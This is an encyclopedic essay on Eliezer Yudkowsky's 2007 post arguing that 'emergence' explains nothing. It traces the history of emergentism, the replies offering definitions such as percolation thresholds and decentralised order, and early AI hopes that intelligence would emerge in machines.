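# "The Futility of Emergence": Yudkowsky's argument that emergence explains nothing

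## Yudkowsky's 2007 argument and the ideas behind it

*The Futility of Emergence* is a short essay on what counts as an explanation. On 26 August 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted it on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning that he wrote with the economist Robin Hanson and others. Yudkowsky is an American writer and self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote several hundred connected posts on reasoning, science and AI, which readers call the Sequences. They moved to the website LessWrong in 2009, and a book edition followed in 2015.

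A property or behaviour of a whole is emergent when it arises from the interaction of the whole's many parts. Ant colonies, traffic jams and minds are common examples. Yudkowsky complained that people who call intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" feel they have explained it when they have explained nothing. By 2007 philosophers had been arguing about the word for over a century and had given it several meanings, and the strength of his complaint depends partly on which one people mean.

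### Emergence before 2007

George Henry Lewes first used "emergence" for a philosophical position in 1875, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. The British emergentists who followed wanted an account of life and mind that needed no separate soul but did not reduce everything to mechanics. C. D. Broad gave the most developed version in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He held that the parts of a whole and their arrangement completely determine its properties, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms do in a molecule of water. Yet he thought those properties "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. Someone has to observe the water first and then write down a new basic law, which Broad called "trans-ordinal", to connect the level of the parts to the level of the whole.

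Soon afterwards quantum chemistry, and later molecular biology, began to supply deductions of the kind that Broad had ruled out, and the doctrine lost most of its following. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim concluded in "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948) that a property is emergent only relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and a list of attributes of those parts. It is emergent if one cannot use the theory to deduce it from those attributes. The same property may stop being emergent under a better theory, so calling it emergent describes the limits of current theory. Hempel and Oppenheim also thought that the older, absolute doctrine had encouraged a resignation that stifled research, an objection that makes up much of Yudkowsky's complaint nearly sixty years later.

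The word came back into favour from the 1970s with the study of complex systems, and many of the scientists who used it meant something milder than Broad had. David Chalmers distinguished the two senses in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), a workshop paper he revised for publication in 2006. A phenomenon is *strongly* emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is *weakly* emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles of the lower level. His example of weak emergence is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. The rules contain nothing about gliders, but working through them step by step produces one.

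Mark Bedau had offered a tighter version of weak emergence in 1997, in which the high-level behaviour can be derived from the low-level rules, but only by simulating them. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes weak emergence, which is compatible with physicalism (the view that everything is ultimately physical), from strong emergence, which is not.

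### Phlogiston, vitalism and the test of expectation

Yudkowsky wrote "The Futility of Emergence" at the end of a series of posts about failed explanations, and it is hard to follow without them. He applies a test from *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, published in July 2007, which is that a belief about the world should change what you expect to see. Suppose you drop a bowling ball from a roof while watching a clock. If you believe that gravity accelerates things at 9.8 metres per second per second and that the building is about 120 metres high, you should expect the crash about five seconds later. Neither belief is a sensation, but together they lead you to expect one. Yudkowsky thought it even better to ask what a belief rules out, and considered a belief that rules out nothing to be idle, however learned it sounds.

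In *Fake Explanations*, a post from that August, Yudkowsky borrowed a classroom joke. Physics students feel a metal plate beside a radiator and find the near side cool and the far side warm. Asked why, one hesitantly suggests heat conduction. The instructor had turned the plate round before they came in. Heat conduction is a real process, but the student uses the phrase to explain a result he would not have expected from its equations. Yudkowsky concluded that "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge".

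The near side of the plate could be warmer or cooler, and a person with no idea which gives each outcome a probability of one half. An explanation that would fit either outcome equally well also gives each one half. Bayes's rule compares two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. That ratio is 0.5 to 0.5 whichever way the plate turns out, so the explanation can never do better than having no idea. A physicist who applies the equations might put 0.95 on the near side being warmer. If it turns out cooler, the result counts heavily against that hypothesis, which gives the physicist a useful reason to check whether someone moved the plate. A fake explanation, in this sense, is a statement that feels like an explanation but would fit any outcome equally well.

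Yudkowsky's historical example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things give off. They said that wood turned to ash because its phlogiston had escaped, and that a flame in a closed vessel went out because the air could hold no more. In *Fake Causality* Yudkowsky objected that the chemists always looked at the result before fitting the theory to it. He described the error as bad bookkeeping. A wet pavement is a reason to think that it has rained, but rain inferred this way is not a further reason to think that the pavement is wet. Phlogiston theorists made much the same mistake when they took the heat of a fire as evidence for phlogiston and then credited phlogiston with predicting the heat.

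This account of phlogiston is too harsh as history. One reader pointed out in the comments that phlogiston theory did imply something testable, that phlogiston has mass, and that chemists gave the theory up because of it. Metals gain weight when they burn, but the theory implied they should lose it. The warning about fitting a cause to its effect is still valid without this example.

Vitalism was the doctrine that living matter moves and grows because of a special force, the *élan vital*. Yudkowsky discussed it in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, which he posted the day before the emergence essay. Someone who explains life by "élan vital" still cannot tell whether a working hand gives off or absorbs heat, unless they have already felt one. His main example is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who placed the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry".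 A reader noticed that Kelvin had added "hitherto entered on".

The more serious objection in that discussion concerned urea. Yudkowsky had written that the chemist Friedrich Wöhler dealt vitalism a major blow by making urea, a component of urine, from ordinary chemicals. But if evidence could count against vitalism, then vitalism had ruled something out and did not fit every outcome. Yudkowsky called this a fair point. He answered that every doctrine of this type does prohibit one experience, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. This concession means that an account can be useless for predicting details and still make a substantive, and false, claim about what science will never manage. Broad's emergentism is similar, because it gives a chemist very little information about water but rules out deducing water's properties from those of its atoms.

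Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the Wöhler example again in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page's title is also a good summary of weak emergence.

People often also connect the essay with the semantic stopsign, an idea Yudkowsky wrote about the same week, although the essay does not use the phrase. A semantic stopsign is a word or answer that makes people stop asking the next question. *Semantic Stopsigns* credits the idea to Jonathan Wallace and gives two examples: "God!" as an answer to why anything exists, and "Liberal democracy!" as one acquaintance's answer to every hard question about regulating new technology. Yudkowsky cautioned, "No word is a stopsign of itself"; a word becomes one when a particular person says it and then fails to consider the obvious next question. He admitted that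 "intelligence" had once been a stopsign for him.

### The post, step by step

Yudkowsky begins *The Futility of Emergence* by observing that phlogiston and vitalism are easy to mock in hindsight, then names emergence as a current theory with the same flaw. He takes the usual definition to be the study of systems whose high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. He objects that, read literally, this definition fits everything in the universe above the level of individual quarks. On that reading, calling a market crash emergent means only that it is not a quark, which does not explain the crash.

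Chalmers had made the same objection in a 1990 newsgroup note, *Thoughts on emergence*, where he set out two unsatisfactory definitions at opposite ends of a range. One, as reprinted in his *Varieties of Emergence*, counts as emergent any property that a system has and its parts lack. He rejected it because filing cabinets and packs of cards would qualify. He then looked for a better definition, which Yudkowsky does not do, and arrived at roughly the idea of complex, interesting function that results from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. Yudkowsky's quark argument is a good one against the loose definition he quotes, but it doesn't work against Broad's, under which hardly anything above quarks would count as emergent, since most of it is deducible in principle.

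Yudkowsky accepts saying that X "emerges from" Y, just as one might say "arises from" or "is caused by", as long as a specific model follows that people can judge on its merits. Gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, according to general relativity, and chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, according to quantum electrodynamics. In each case the physics is the explanation and the verb only introduces it. Yudkowsky objects to offering the noun "emergence" alone as an explanation. He sees no difference between that and saying that gravity is explained by "arisence" or that chemistry is "an arising phenomenon", which nobody would accept.

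Yudkowsky then says that people commonly do offer emergence alone as an explanation. This step of his argument has the least support. He writes that he has lost track of how often he has heard "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" said as though it settled the matter, but he quotes no one, and several readers immediately replied that they had only ever used the word as a description.

Assuming that people do talk this way, Yudkowsky checks the sentence against four signs of a mysterious answer that he had listed the day before. One sign is that the answer ends people's curiosity without changing what they expect to happen. He writes that curiosity "feels sated, but it has not been fed". Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent cannot make any new predictions about how a mind will behave.

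Another is that the hypothesis has no moving parts, meaning components that one could change to work out what would follow. A model of ant foraging might have each ant leave a scent trail on the way home from food, with other ants preferring the stronger trail and the scent fading at some rate. One can then work out that doubling this rate would tend to make the colony lose track of distant food. Saying "The colony's foraging is emergent" specifies no such rate to change.

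The sign about pride is that the people who give the answer cherish their ignorance. Yudkowsky accuses believers in emergence of admitting that they do not know the internals, being proud of it, and contrasting their science with merely mundane ones. He names nobody here either, but Samuel Alexander, one of the British emergentists, would have been an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing in 1920 that we must accept the emergence of life with "natural piety" because it "admits no explanation". The accusation fits someone who writes simulations of ant colonies much less well. The last sign is that the phenomenon stays as mysterious after the answer as it was before, which is clearly true of the bare sentence about intelligence.

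Yudkowsky then gives the reader two exercises. One is to delete the word "emergent" from a sentence and see whether the meaning changes. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". The behaviour of an ant colony, "the emergent outcome of the interactions of many individual ants", becomes the outcome of those interactions. Neither sentence loses any information, since the first still attributes intelligence to neurons and the second still attributes the colony's behaviour to the ants' interactions.

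For the ants, he prefers to say that a colony consists of ants, and that we can predict some aspects of its behaviour with models that include only individual ants, "without any global colony variables", which shows that we understand how those aspects arise. This claim would be false if predicting the colony's foraging required some quantity that belongs to the colony as a whole and to no individual ant. It also covers only some aspects of colony behaviour. It is the best line in the essay because it shows what people who say "emergent" could have said. His critics soon asked whether they had meant it all along.

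The result of the deletion exercise depends on what the reader takes "emergent" to mean, so the exercise is less decisive than it looks. Under Bedau's definition, "emergent outcome" tells the reader that the only way to get from the rules for ants to the colony's behaviour is to run the simulation, and deleting "emergent" removes that information. A reader who has only the loose definition in mind loses no information when the word is deleted.

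Yudkowsky's other exercise is to replace "emergent" with "magical", the word he says people had to use before they had "emergent". Human intelligence becomes "a magical product of neurons firing", life becomes a magical phenomenon, and the colony's behaviour becomes the magical outcome of the interactions of many ants. He asks whether each new sentence doesn't convey exactly as much about how the thing behaves, and fit exactly the same outcomes, as the old one. He is right about behaviour, since neither version lets anyone predict what the ants will do tomorrow. The two words still differ in what they suggest about how to study the colony. A person who calls it magical has no reason to study ants, whereas the weak sense of "emergent" implies that the explanation lies in the rules the ants follow.

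The comparison had some basis. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is Emergence Magic?* looked for real cases and found an interview with Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on emergence. Asked what emergence is, Johnson began, "Emergence is something magical that happens in certain systems". He then described simple agents that interact by simple rules, and said that "somehow" a higher order results. Johnson does identify the parts and their interactions, but he says "somehow" where Yudkowsky would want a model.

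Yudkowsky ends the essay by arguing that emergence is popular because it is "the junk food of curiosity." He says that people can use it to explain anything, that explaining things feels good, and that a few science classes do not change human psychology.

### A narrow claim and a broad one

Yudkowsky conflates the narrow claim that the word "emergence" explains nothing by itself with the much broader claim that we would lose nothing by dropping the concept.

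The passage on grammar supports only the narrow claim. Yudkowsky accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows, and he says he is protesting against the noun as an explanation in its own right, so the word still has a legitimate use. The four signs also concern what happens when someone offers "emergence" as an answer. Neither point counts against a biologist who calls foraging emergent and then spends ten years finding out how it works.

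The broad claim appears elsewhere in the essay. Yudkowsky puts emergence itself in the same class as phlogiston, rather than just criticizing how some people talk about it. If the quark argument works, the term doesn't distinguish anything from anything else, so it is no better as a description than as an explanation. The deletion exercise is worded to cover *any* sentence containing "emergent", including those not meant as explanations. In the comments, Yudkowsky pressed the broad claim harder and challenged readers to say what emergence is not.

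The narrow claim is nearly undeniable. The broad claim assumes that the loose definition of emergence is the only one in use, which was false in 2007 because Broad, Bedau and Chalmers had already published others. Yudkowsky could fairly say that most people who use the word in conversation have not chosen among the definitions.

A few days later, Yudkowsky took the narrow view himself in *Say Not "Complexity"*. He describes asking Marcello, a young mathematician who later worked with him on AI theory, how an AI might discover the laws of a Rubik's Cube. Marcello began to answer that the AI would need "complexity", and Yudkowsky stopped him, objecting that the word did not make any particular outcome more likely than another. Marcello saw the point, compared the word to "emergence", and started to think about how the AI might actually do it. Yudkowsky added that complexity is a perfectly good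 concept with mathematical definitions, and that "only usages are correct or incorrect." He thought Marcello's mistake had been to try to get something for nothing. Chalmers had used the same phrase in *Varieties of Emergence* for the feeling that makes emergence attractive, and thought that a good definition ought to capture that feeling.

The two of them then agreed to say "magic" in their own work whenever they met a step they did not understand, as in "X magically does Y". Yudkowsky had used that word as an insult in the essay on emergence, but here he recommends it over "complexity" and "emergence" because nobody who writes "magic" in the middle of a design will mistake it for a finished part.

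## Replies from 2007 to 2025: what the word "emergent" can rule out

Most readers who disagreed with *The Futility of Emergence* in 2007 objected by offering examples of emergence, such as traffic jams, markets and magnets. Yudkowsky had just spent weeks arguing that the strength of an idea lies in what it rules out. He wrote of feeling "the first faint tinges of despair" and demanded, "Tell me what it isn't!" The demand was reasonable, because even a long list of examples cannot show that the word "emergent" rules anything out.

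One reader had suggested superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and ferromagnetism, the permanent magnetism of iron. Yudkowsky answered, "Yes. So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism. That's the problem." In 2010 a commenter called Perplexed replied that this was false, because a lump of metal that does not superconduct consists of smaller lumps that do not superconduct either, so nothing new appears in the whole.

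Another reader thought the two meant different things, because Yudkowsky might have been referring to ordinary electrical conduction. That is a collective property too, as a single atom has no resistance to measure. On this reading his sentence is correct, but his argument still fails, because the word "emergent" would be empty only if it covered both a property and the mere absence of that property. Two different properties can both be emergent, just as cats and dogs are both mammals.

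Perplexed calls a property emergent when the whole has it and the parts lack it. Chalmers had already rejected this definition because it would give even filing cabinets emergent properties. It answers Yudkowsky's challenge, but only by defining emergence very broadly.

### Order without a planner

The commenters conchis and mtraven gave a more practical definition of emergent order as order that nobody designed or directs. Calling a bee colony emergent in this sense rules out explanations that rely on a designer or director, though it doesn't explain how the colony works. Biologists now attribute the colony's activity to many bees acting separately, whereas people used to think the queen ran it. Similarly, prices in a market economy emerge from many transactions, whereas an office sets them in a planned economy.

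Jadagul, another commenter, passed on a story about a Russian economic ministry delegation that visited England in the early 1990s to see how a market economy worked. Their hosts showed them an open-air food market, which impressed them, and afterwards an official asked who set the price of rice. If someone had answered "Nobody, it's emergent," he would have learned something new and would not have needed to look for the person in charge.

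Steven Johnson, a popular writer on emergence, was already using the word this way in a 2001 Salon interview, *The emergent new order*. He said that "everybody and nobody" produces an ant colony's collective intelligence. He gave the same answer to the question of who had decided that Manhattan's West Village should be an artists' quarter for some 120 years.

One commenter gave an example from *Asheron's Call*, an early online role-playing game. Its designers meant players to kill monsters and gain levels, but some players instead sacrificed their characters to rabbits, which gradually gained levels. The commenter called only the sacrifices emergent.

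Yudkowsky then asked why the concept was useful, how it increased anyone's power to predict, and whether anyone could force him to use it or something equivalent. In this sense, the word helps predict what happens when a bee is removed. If a queen directs the foraging, removing her should stop it at once, but if nobody directs it, the foraging should carry on for a while without her, and removing any other single bee should hardly matter.

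But "decentralised" would mean the same thing with less room for confusion. Calling intelligence emergent in this sense also adds little, and intelligence was the case Yudkowsky cared about most. It tells us that intelligence needs no designer and no neuron directing the others. A creationist would learn something from that, but a neuroscientist already knows it and wants to know what the neurons are doing. The quark argument therefore fails against this definition, but the complaint about intelligence mostly holds.

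### Description or explanation

Perplexed also accused Yudkowsky of "tilting at windmills", because people outside philosophy almost never offer emergence as an explanation. Tim Tyler, another regular commenter, also thought the word classifies things rather than explaining them. A biologist who says that whales are mammals has not explained whales either, and nobody objects. One reader had found that scientists use "emergent" as the opposite of a semantic stopsign, to mark an area that deserves more research.

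Yudkowsky had quoted nobody using the word as he described. During a later group rereading on LessWrong, someone asked for one otherwise sensible person who had. A reader mentioned his mother, a wildlife biologist, who had suggested that free will might be an "emergent property". Another cited a book on neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make decisions. By that reader's account, its introduction suggests that some psychological phenomena may be impossible in principle to reduce to lower-level science because they are emergent. The book is the better example because it offers emergence as a reason for a claim, though the reader added that this was a side remark with no effect on the rest of the book.

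In 2025 a commenter searched the web for "the power of emergence" and found the interview in which Johnson called emergence "something magical". Others objected that a search for such a breathless phrase will turn up similar writing, and that a popular author is a much easier target than Lord Kelvin. Boing Boing's *Steven Johnson on the WELL* (2002) reproduces a passage in which Johnson describes emergence in much the same way but plainly, without "magical" or "somehow", so one loose word in an interview is weak evidence of what he believed.

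In *Emergence in Cognitive Science* (2010), the Stanford psychologist James McClelland lists what psychologists can understand as "emergents": units, rules, the central executive (the supposed manager of attention), declarative memory, developmental stages and sensitive periods. A word that covers so much of psychology does not separate many things within it. Calling symbols and rules emergent does, however, conflict with the older symbolic approach, which holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols. McClelland reports the view that symbols and rules are only approximate descriptions of what simpler processes produce together.

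In another article, written with colleagues, McClelland (2010) starts from the elaborate nests that ants dig without a blueprint. The ants are sensitive to certain gases, and when these build up, they carry grains of dirt outside. The gas escapes, and the structure of the nest is a by-product. This explanation is specific enough to predict that ventilating a nest artificially would reduce digging. The article then says that human thoughts are "likewise" the emergent consequence of much simpler processes, but that sentence includes no equivalent of the gas or the dirt. McClelland has spent much of his career building models that might supply one, so it would be unfair to call "emergent" a stopsign here, but the sentence alone explains very little about thought.

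Others have made the same complaint as Yudkowsky. The essayist Freddie deBoer, quoted in The New Atlantis, thinks people call intelligence emergent to avoid admitting that they don't know what is happening or where. *A better way of thinking about emergence* (2023), a blog post sympathetic to complexity science, includes a gushing paragraph about emergence as the wonder of life, then says that the paragraph is made up but that there are plenty like it, by everyone from spiritualists to academics.

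The philosopher John Heil attacked emergence again in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, an article for the Institute of Art and Ideas. A reader named Bry Willis replied in May 2026 that people use the word in two ways. When hydrogen and oxygen make water, it names a property explained by how the atoms are organised. In Heil's examples, people use it as if naming the transition explained it. Willis seems right that both uses exist. Yudkowsky wrote that the second is the common one, but showing that would take a count, which these examples don't provide.

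### Percolation

Jed Harris, another commenter in 2007, accepted that the concept needed negative examples and tried to give a definition that had some. Harris considered a large collection of interacting elements with a property that can be measured for the whole collection, and asked when people would and wouldn't want to call that property emergent. Harris's example, percolation, shows the difference well.

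A sheet is divided into square cells. Each cell is metal with probability *p*, independently of the others, and otherwise plastic. Electricity passes between metal cells that share an edge. Can a current get from the top of the sheet to the bottom?

On a two-by-two sheet, current can flow only if at least one column is metal all the way down. Each column is all metal with probability *p*², so the chance that at least one is equals 1 − (1 − *p*²)². That is about 44% when *p* is 50% and about 67% when *p* is 65%. On a sheet of 1,000 cells by 1,000, the same increase in *p* takes the chance from almost zero to almost 100%. Nearly all of the change happens when *p* is close to 59.3%, and on an infinitely large sheet the chance jumps sharply at that value.

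Meanwhile the amount of metal rises smoothly, from about 500,000 cells to about 650,000. Nobody would call this amount emergent, because it is a simple sum over the cells. Whether a path crosses the sheet is not such a sum, because no single cell crosses the sheet and the effect of adding a metal cell depends on where all the others are.

Yudkowsky conceded that Harris seemed "to be rising to the challenge". He asked whether the property was a fact about the thing or a perspective on it and, if a perspective, whether it described ignorance or knowledge. The answers favour Harris in the case of percolation, because the threshold is a fact about the grid and would be the same for someone who could calculate it instantly. Some other definitions in the thread hold up less well. If a feature of a game is emergent because it surprised the designers, the word describes their ignorance, and the feature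 would not be emergent for a designer who had foreseen it.

The percolation model also yields predictions that the word "emergent" alone does not. If current could pass between cells that touch only at a corner, the threshold would fall to about 40.7%. With hexagonal cells it would be exactly 50%. In a single long row, one plastic cell anywhere breaks the circuit, so nearly every cell would have to be metal. In a sheet 100 times as wide, the range of *p* over which the chance of conduction climbs would be about 30 times narrower. "Conduction across the sheet is emergent" gives none of these numbers and does not even imply that there is a threshold. It gives an engineer little more than a reason not to extrapolate from a half-filled sheet.

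A precise definition can still exclude very little. One reader proposed a formula based on Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A system of *n* identical parts would count as emergent if a good approximation of the whole had a *K* much smaller than *n* times the *K* of one part. The idea was sensible, since a few equations describe flowing water very well, whereas an account of every molecule would be impossibly long. But if the parts really are identical, a program can describe one and repeat it *n* times with hardly any extra code, so even a neat stack of bricks would count as emergent.

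### Knowing the laws without being able to build the whole

The physicist Philip Anderson had given what is still the best scientific case for the concept in "More Is Different", published in *Science* in 1972. Anderson accepted reductionism but denied that it implies what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows the fundamental laws could work out the rest of the world from them. He thought new concepts and new kinds of behaviour appear at each level of size and complexity, and that finding them is as fundamental as particle physics.

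His examples concern symmetry. In an ammonia molecule, one nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. It flips to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule favours neither side, as the symmetry of the laws requires. A sugar molecule is much larger and exists in a left-handed and a right-handed form. The laws allow it to flip too, but in practice it never does. Sugar from living things is all of one hand, and explaining why requires studying the history of life. The same laws govern the atoms in both molecules, but studying those laws alone would not lead anyone to expect this difference.

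Yudkowsky accepts most of this. In his later writing on reductionism, he agrees that nobody can model a Boeing 747 quark by quark, and that engineers need a map with several levels, including wings and airflow. He denies only that the world itself has levels. Anderson's argument does not depend on the world having levels, so the two disagree little about the physics. They differ over whether the gap between knowing the laws and constructing the whole from them deserves a name.

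The word "emergent" has a practical use. During the later rereading on LessWrong, a reader observed that an emergent feature of a computer program is harder to maintain than one that somebody wrote directly. Another replied that some emergent behaviour persists through many changes to the parts, and that studying single elements closely is usually a bad way to understand it. Physicists understand the flow of water much better than they understand the exact forces between its molecules. This is useful advice about where to look, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's preference for models of a colony that contain only individual ants. In each case, someone must also first show that the details of the parts don't matter.

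### "A different meaning every time"

Eric Raymond, a programmer known for his writing on open-source software, objected to the essay on different grounds. He took "emergent" to signal the specific belief that no possible account of intelligence can use only neurons and subsystems of neurons as its units of explanation. Yudkowsky replied in 2009 that many people had told him the word has a useful meaning, and that "it's a different meaning every time." He compared this to a discussion in which two theologians may say "God" without defining it.

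The definitions do differ, though some readers denied it, because the same thing can be emergent under one and not under another. The reader who had proposed superconductivity would call liquid water emergent, but not a single water molecule, which has too few parts. Broad's emergentism had applied to the molecule. An ant colony's foraging is emergent if the word means that nobody directs it, but it fails Raymond's test if models that contain only ants can fully explain it.

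This counts against using the word without a definition, but not against every definition. People also disagree about what "cause" and "bias" mean, as a reader pointed out to Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, but they still use both words. When someone asked whether "intelligence" had the same problem, Yudkowsky replied that he tried to say "optimization" as much as he could get away with. He is being consistent, but he also concedes that vagueness alone does not put a word in the same class as phlogiston.

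Under Raymond's own definition, the claim that intelligence is emergent rules out a great deal, since it would be false if someone explained intelligence entirely in terms of neurons. Such a bold claim needs an argument, and calling intelligence emergent does not supply one.

### Redefining the word

In *The Reality of Emergence*, DragonGod (2017) defended the concept with an analogy from programming. The sentence "Quicksort is a recursive algorithm" means that quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, works by applying itself to smaller pieces of the list. Deleting "recursive" or replacing it with "magical" would lose this information, even though the sentence doesn't explain how to write quicksort. DragonGod thought "emergent" is informative in the same way, since a property is emergent if it arises from the interaction of the parts and no part has it to any degree. Calling consciousness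 an emergent property of the brain therefore predicts that single neurons are not conscious at all.

The analogy answers Yudkowsky's deletion exercise if both speakers share the definition, as programmers do with "recursive". The prediction is less impressive, because it concerns neurons rather than minds, and few people expected a neuron to be conscious. A commenter, gjm, also showed that the definition is very broad. Under it, weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of a brain, because no neuron weighs that much, and being able to run Microsoft Windows is an emergent property of a computer, because its "H" key can't do so alone. Requiring the property to be of a new kind would exclude such cases, but gjm found "new kind" about as fuzzy as "emergent". Another commenter, philh, thought that the post had missed the point, because DragonGod had explained what the word meant to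 DragonGod, which did not show that Yudkowsky was wrong about how it worked for other people.

*Emergence Spirals*, a June 2025 post on the blog Non-Zero-Sum Games, returns to the same dispute and reserves "emergent" for systems that build up order. On this view, the noise and heat from a road network are not emergent because they only add disorder. In the post's account, friction such as congestion disturbs a stable system until it settles into a new balance, which then supports further developments, as roads made mass food distribution possible. The post treats convergence as a sign of this cycle. Its examples are eyes, which have evolved independently more than twenty times, and a slime mould whose feeding network resembles the Tokyo railway.

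The post rests partly on a misreading. It treats Yudkowsky's sentence about gravity arising from curved spacetime as mockery, but he had offered it as an example of using "arise" properly. The post's definition is also hard to apply. When a reader asked what "complex" meant in it, the author answered "intricately ordered", which leaves the reader to judge what is intricate.

The commenter who had found the Johnson interview complained more generally that people who dislike a criticism of an idea often give the idea's name to a different one without answering the criticism. The author replied that Yudkowsky had dismissed the whole term because some people use it vaguely, and that a better definition was therefore a proper response. The commenter is right about Yudkowsky's narrow claim, which no new definition can refute. A definition could refute the broad claim, as the author says, but it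 would have to exclude something and still cover roughly what people already call emergent. Harris's percolation example and the definition about planners come closer to that than either of these later posts.

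## The hope that intelligence would emerge in machines, and how it fared

When Yudkowsky wrote his essay, some AI researchers had spent two decades building machines from which they hoped intelligence would emerge. The best known was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Earlier mobile robots, such as Shakey in the late 1960s, used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model and followed it. They were extremely slow, even in specially prepared rooms. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) proposed doing without the model, arguing that "the world is its own best model" and a robot can always look again.

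*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes his first robot, Allen, which had three layers of control. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, four times as strong at half the distance, and added up the forces to get a direction. A reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it. The second layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so and combined it with those forces. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them, measuring how far the robot had moved to correct for the lower layers' swerves. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture, because each new layer builds on the ones below and leaves them running.

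Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, each ran on a single chip of 256 logic gates. One layer of control drew the car towards anything that moved, and a lower one stopped it when something came too close. Together they made the car follow things at a short distance, although neither contained an instruction to do that. Brooks said that seemingly goal-directed behaviour emerged from simpler behaviours without goals. This use of "emerged" meets Yudkowsky's standard because it comes with a specific model, which implies, for instance, that without the lower layer the car would run into whatever it was chasing.

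In 1990 Brooks admitted that nobody was close to human-level intelligence, and asked whether people on his own side were "romantically hoping for magic from nothing". He thought the older school relied on emergence too, since it expected intelligence to come from simple numerical scores that guided a search through symbols. A year later he wrote that he believed his approach could be extended to "cover the whole story". His main reason was that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, but only a few million to get from early humans to expert knowledge. He concluded that reasoning should be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react. Even if he was right, nobody could work out from this which layer to add after Allen's third.

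Brooks pointed out that his work had nothing to do with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted during training, but neural network enthusiasts had a similar hope. According to *The Emergent Mind*, a podcast episode from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, a key idea of the early theory showed that perception, memory and decision-making could emerge from interactions between simple units. Danny Hillis, who designed computers with many processors working in parallel, made programs of random instructions compete and let the winners produce new generations. The introduction to Hillis's *Close to Singularity* suggests that this might well lead to the first machine that truly thinks.

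### Calculators, wagons and mysterious machines

Yudkowsky argued against such hopes in several posts. The first, *Artificial Addition* (2007), is a parable about people who can add but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators look up answers that experts have typed in, but only for numbers up to a hundred, so adding two hundred and two hundred returns an error. Some people want to enter more facts, or to have the machine learn how numbers are related by looking at apples or reading the web. Others want to evolve an adder, scan a brain, or wait for enough computing power, which one of them expects between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning on 27 April 2031. Someone wants a bottom-up approach that will "make arithmetic emerge", and someone else wants to train a neural network without ever learning how it adds.

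None of them tries to find out what addition is. Yudkowsky thought that people who call intelligence emergent or unknowable fail to admit that they lack an insight somebody could have. His real-life example was the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a burglar alarm goes off, there has probably been a burglar, but if you then hear of a small earthquake, there probably hasn't. Ordinary logic handles this badly, because new information never cancels a proved conclusion. Researchers wrote dozens of special logics to work around the problem before Pearl's probabilistic networks solved it with a single method. Yudkowsky concluded, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," but the example shows only that one insight can replace many workarounds.

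In 2008 Yudkowsky criticized Brooks's approach to robotics. He imagined a wagon-builder whose wooden wagons keep catching fire, and who decides to build with "nonwood" instead and sell "nonapples" at market. Nonwood is not a material anyone can buy. Likewise, Yudkowsky argued, ruling out a central model, a central plan and common timing does not yet give a robot a design, because the programmer must still decide what to use in place of each.

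He contrasted Brooks with Sebastian Thrun, whose team at Stanford had won a 2005 race for driverless cars. Thrun had earlier written CES, a programming language with probabilities built in, so that a program could combine readings from several unreliable sensors. It also let the programmer leave parts of a program to be learned from training examples. Thrun used CES to write a 137-line program for a robot that delivered mail along corridors, and trained it in under two hours. He reported that comparable systems usually needed at least a hundred times as much code. He also cut a 5,000-line program for working out a robot's position to 52 lines.

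The comparison is a little unfair to Brooks, because Allen's layers are about as concrete as anything in Thrun's robot. Yudkowsky conceded that the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which he understood to use Brooks's architecture, had earned far more than the prize for the race. A reader who was later well known as the blogger Scott Alexander defended nonapples in general. He argued that if everyone is stuck in the same attractive dead end, telling them to leave may be most of the help they need, and Yudkowsky called that a fair point.

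Brooks's method had a different weakness, because a programmer had to invent every new layer and make it work with all the others. CES avoided some of this work by letting the programmer leave functions unwritten and using gradient descent to fill them in. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges numbers in whichever direction reduces the error, and engineers now use it to train large neural networks. This was the part of Thrun's work that was developed furthest, which is awkward for the argument that one should understand a thing before building it.

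*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) opens with a conversation between Yudkowsky and a man who loves neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answers that this ignorance cannot be what makes them work, and that not knowing how your AI works "is not good. It is bad." Even if such a machine could be built, he says, its builders would have no grounds for predicting that it would do anything good. When the man suggests copying the brain, Yudkowsky replies that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly, and that you need the concept of lift.

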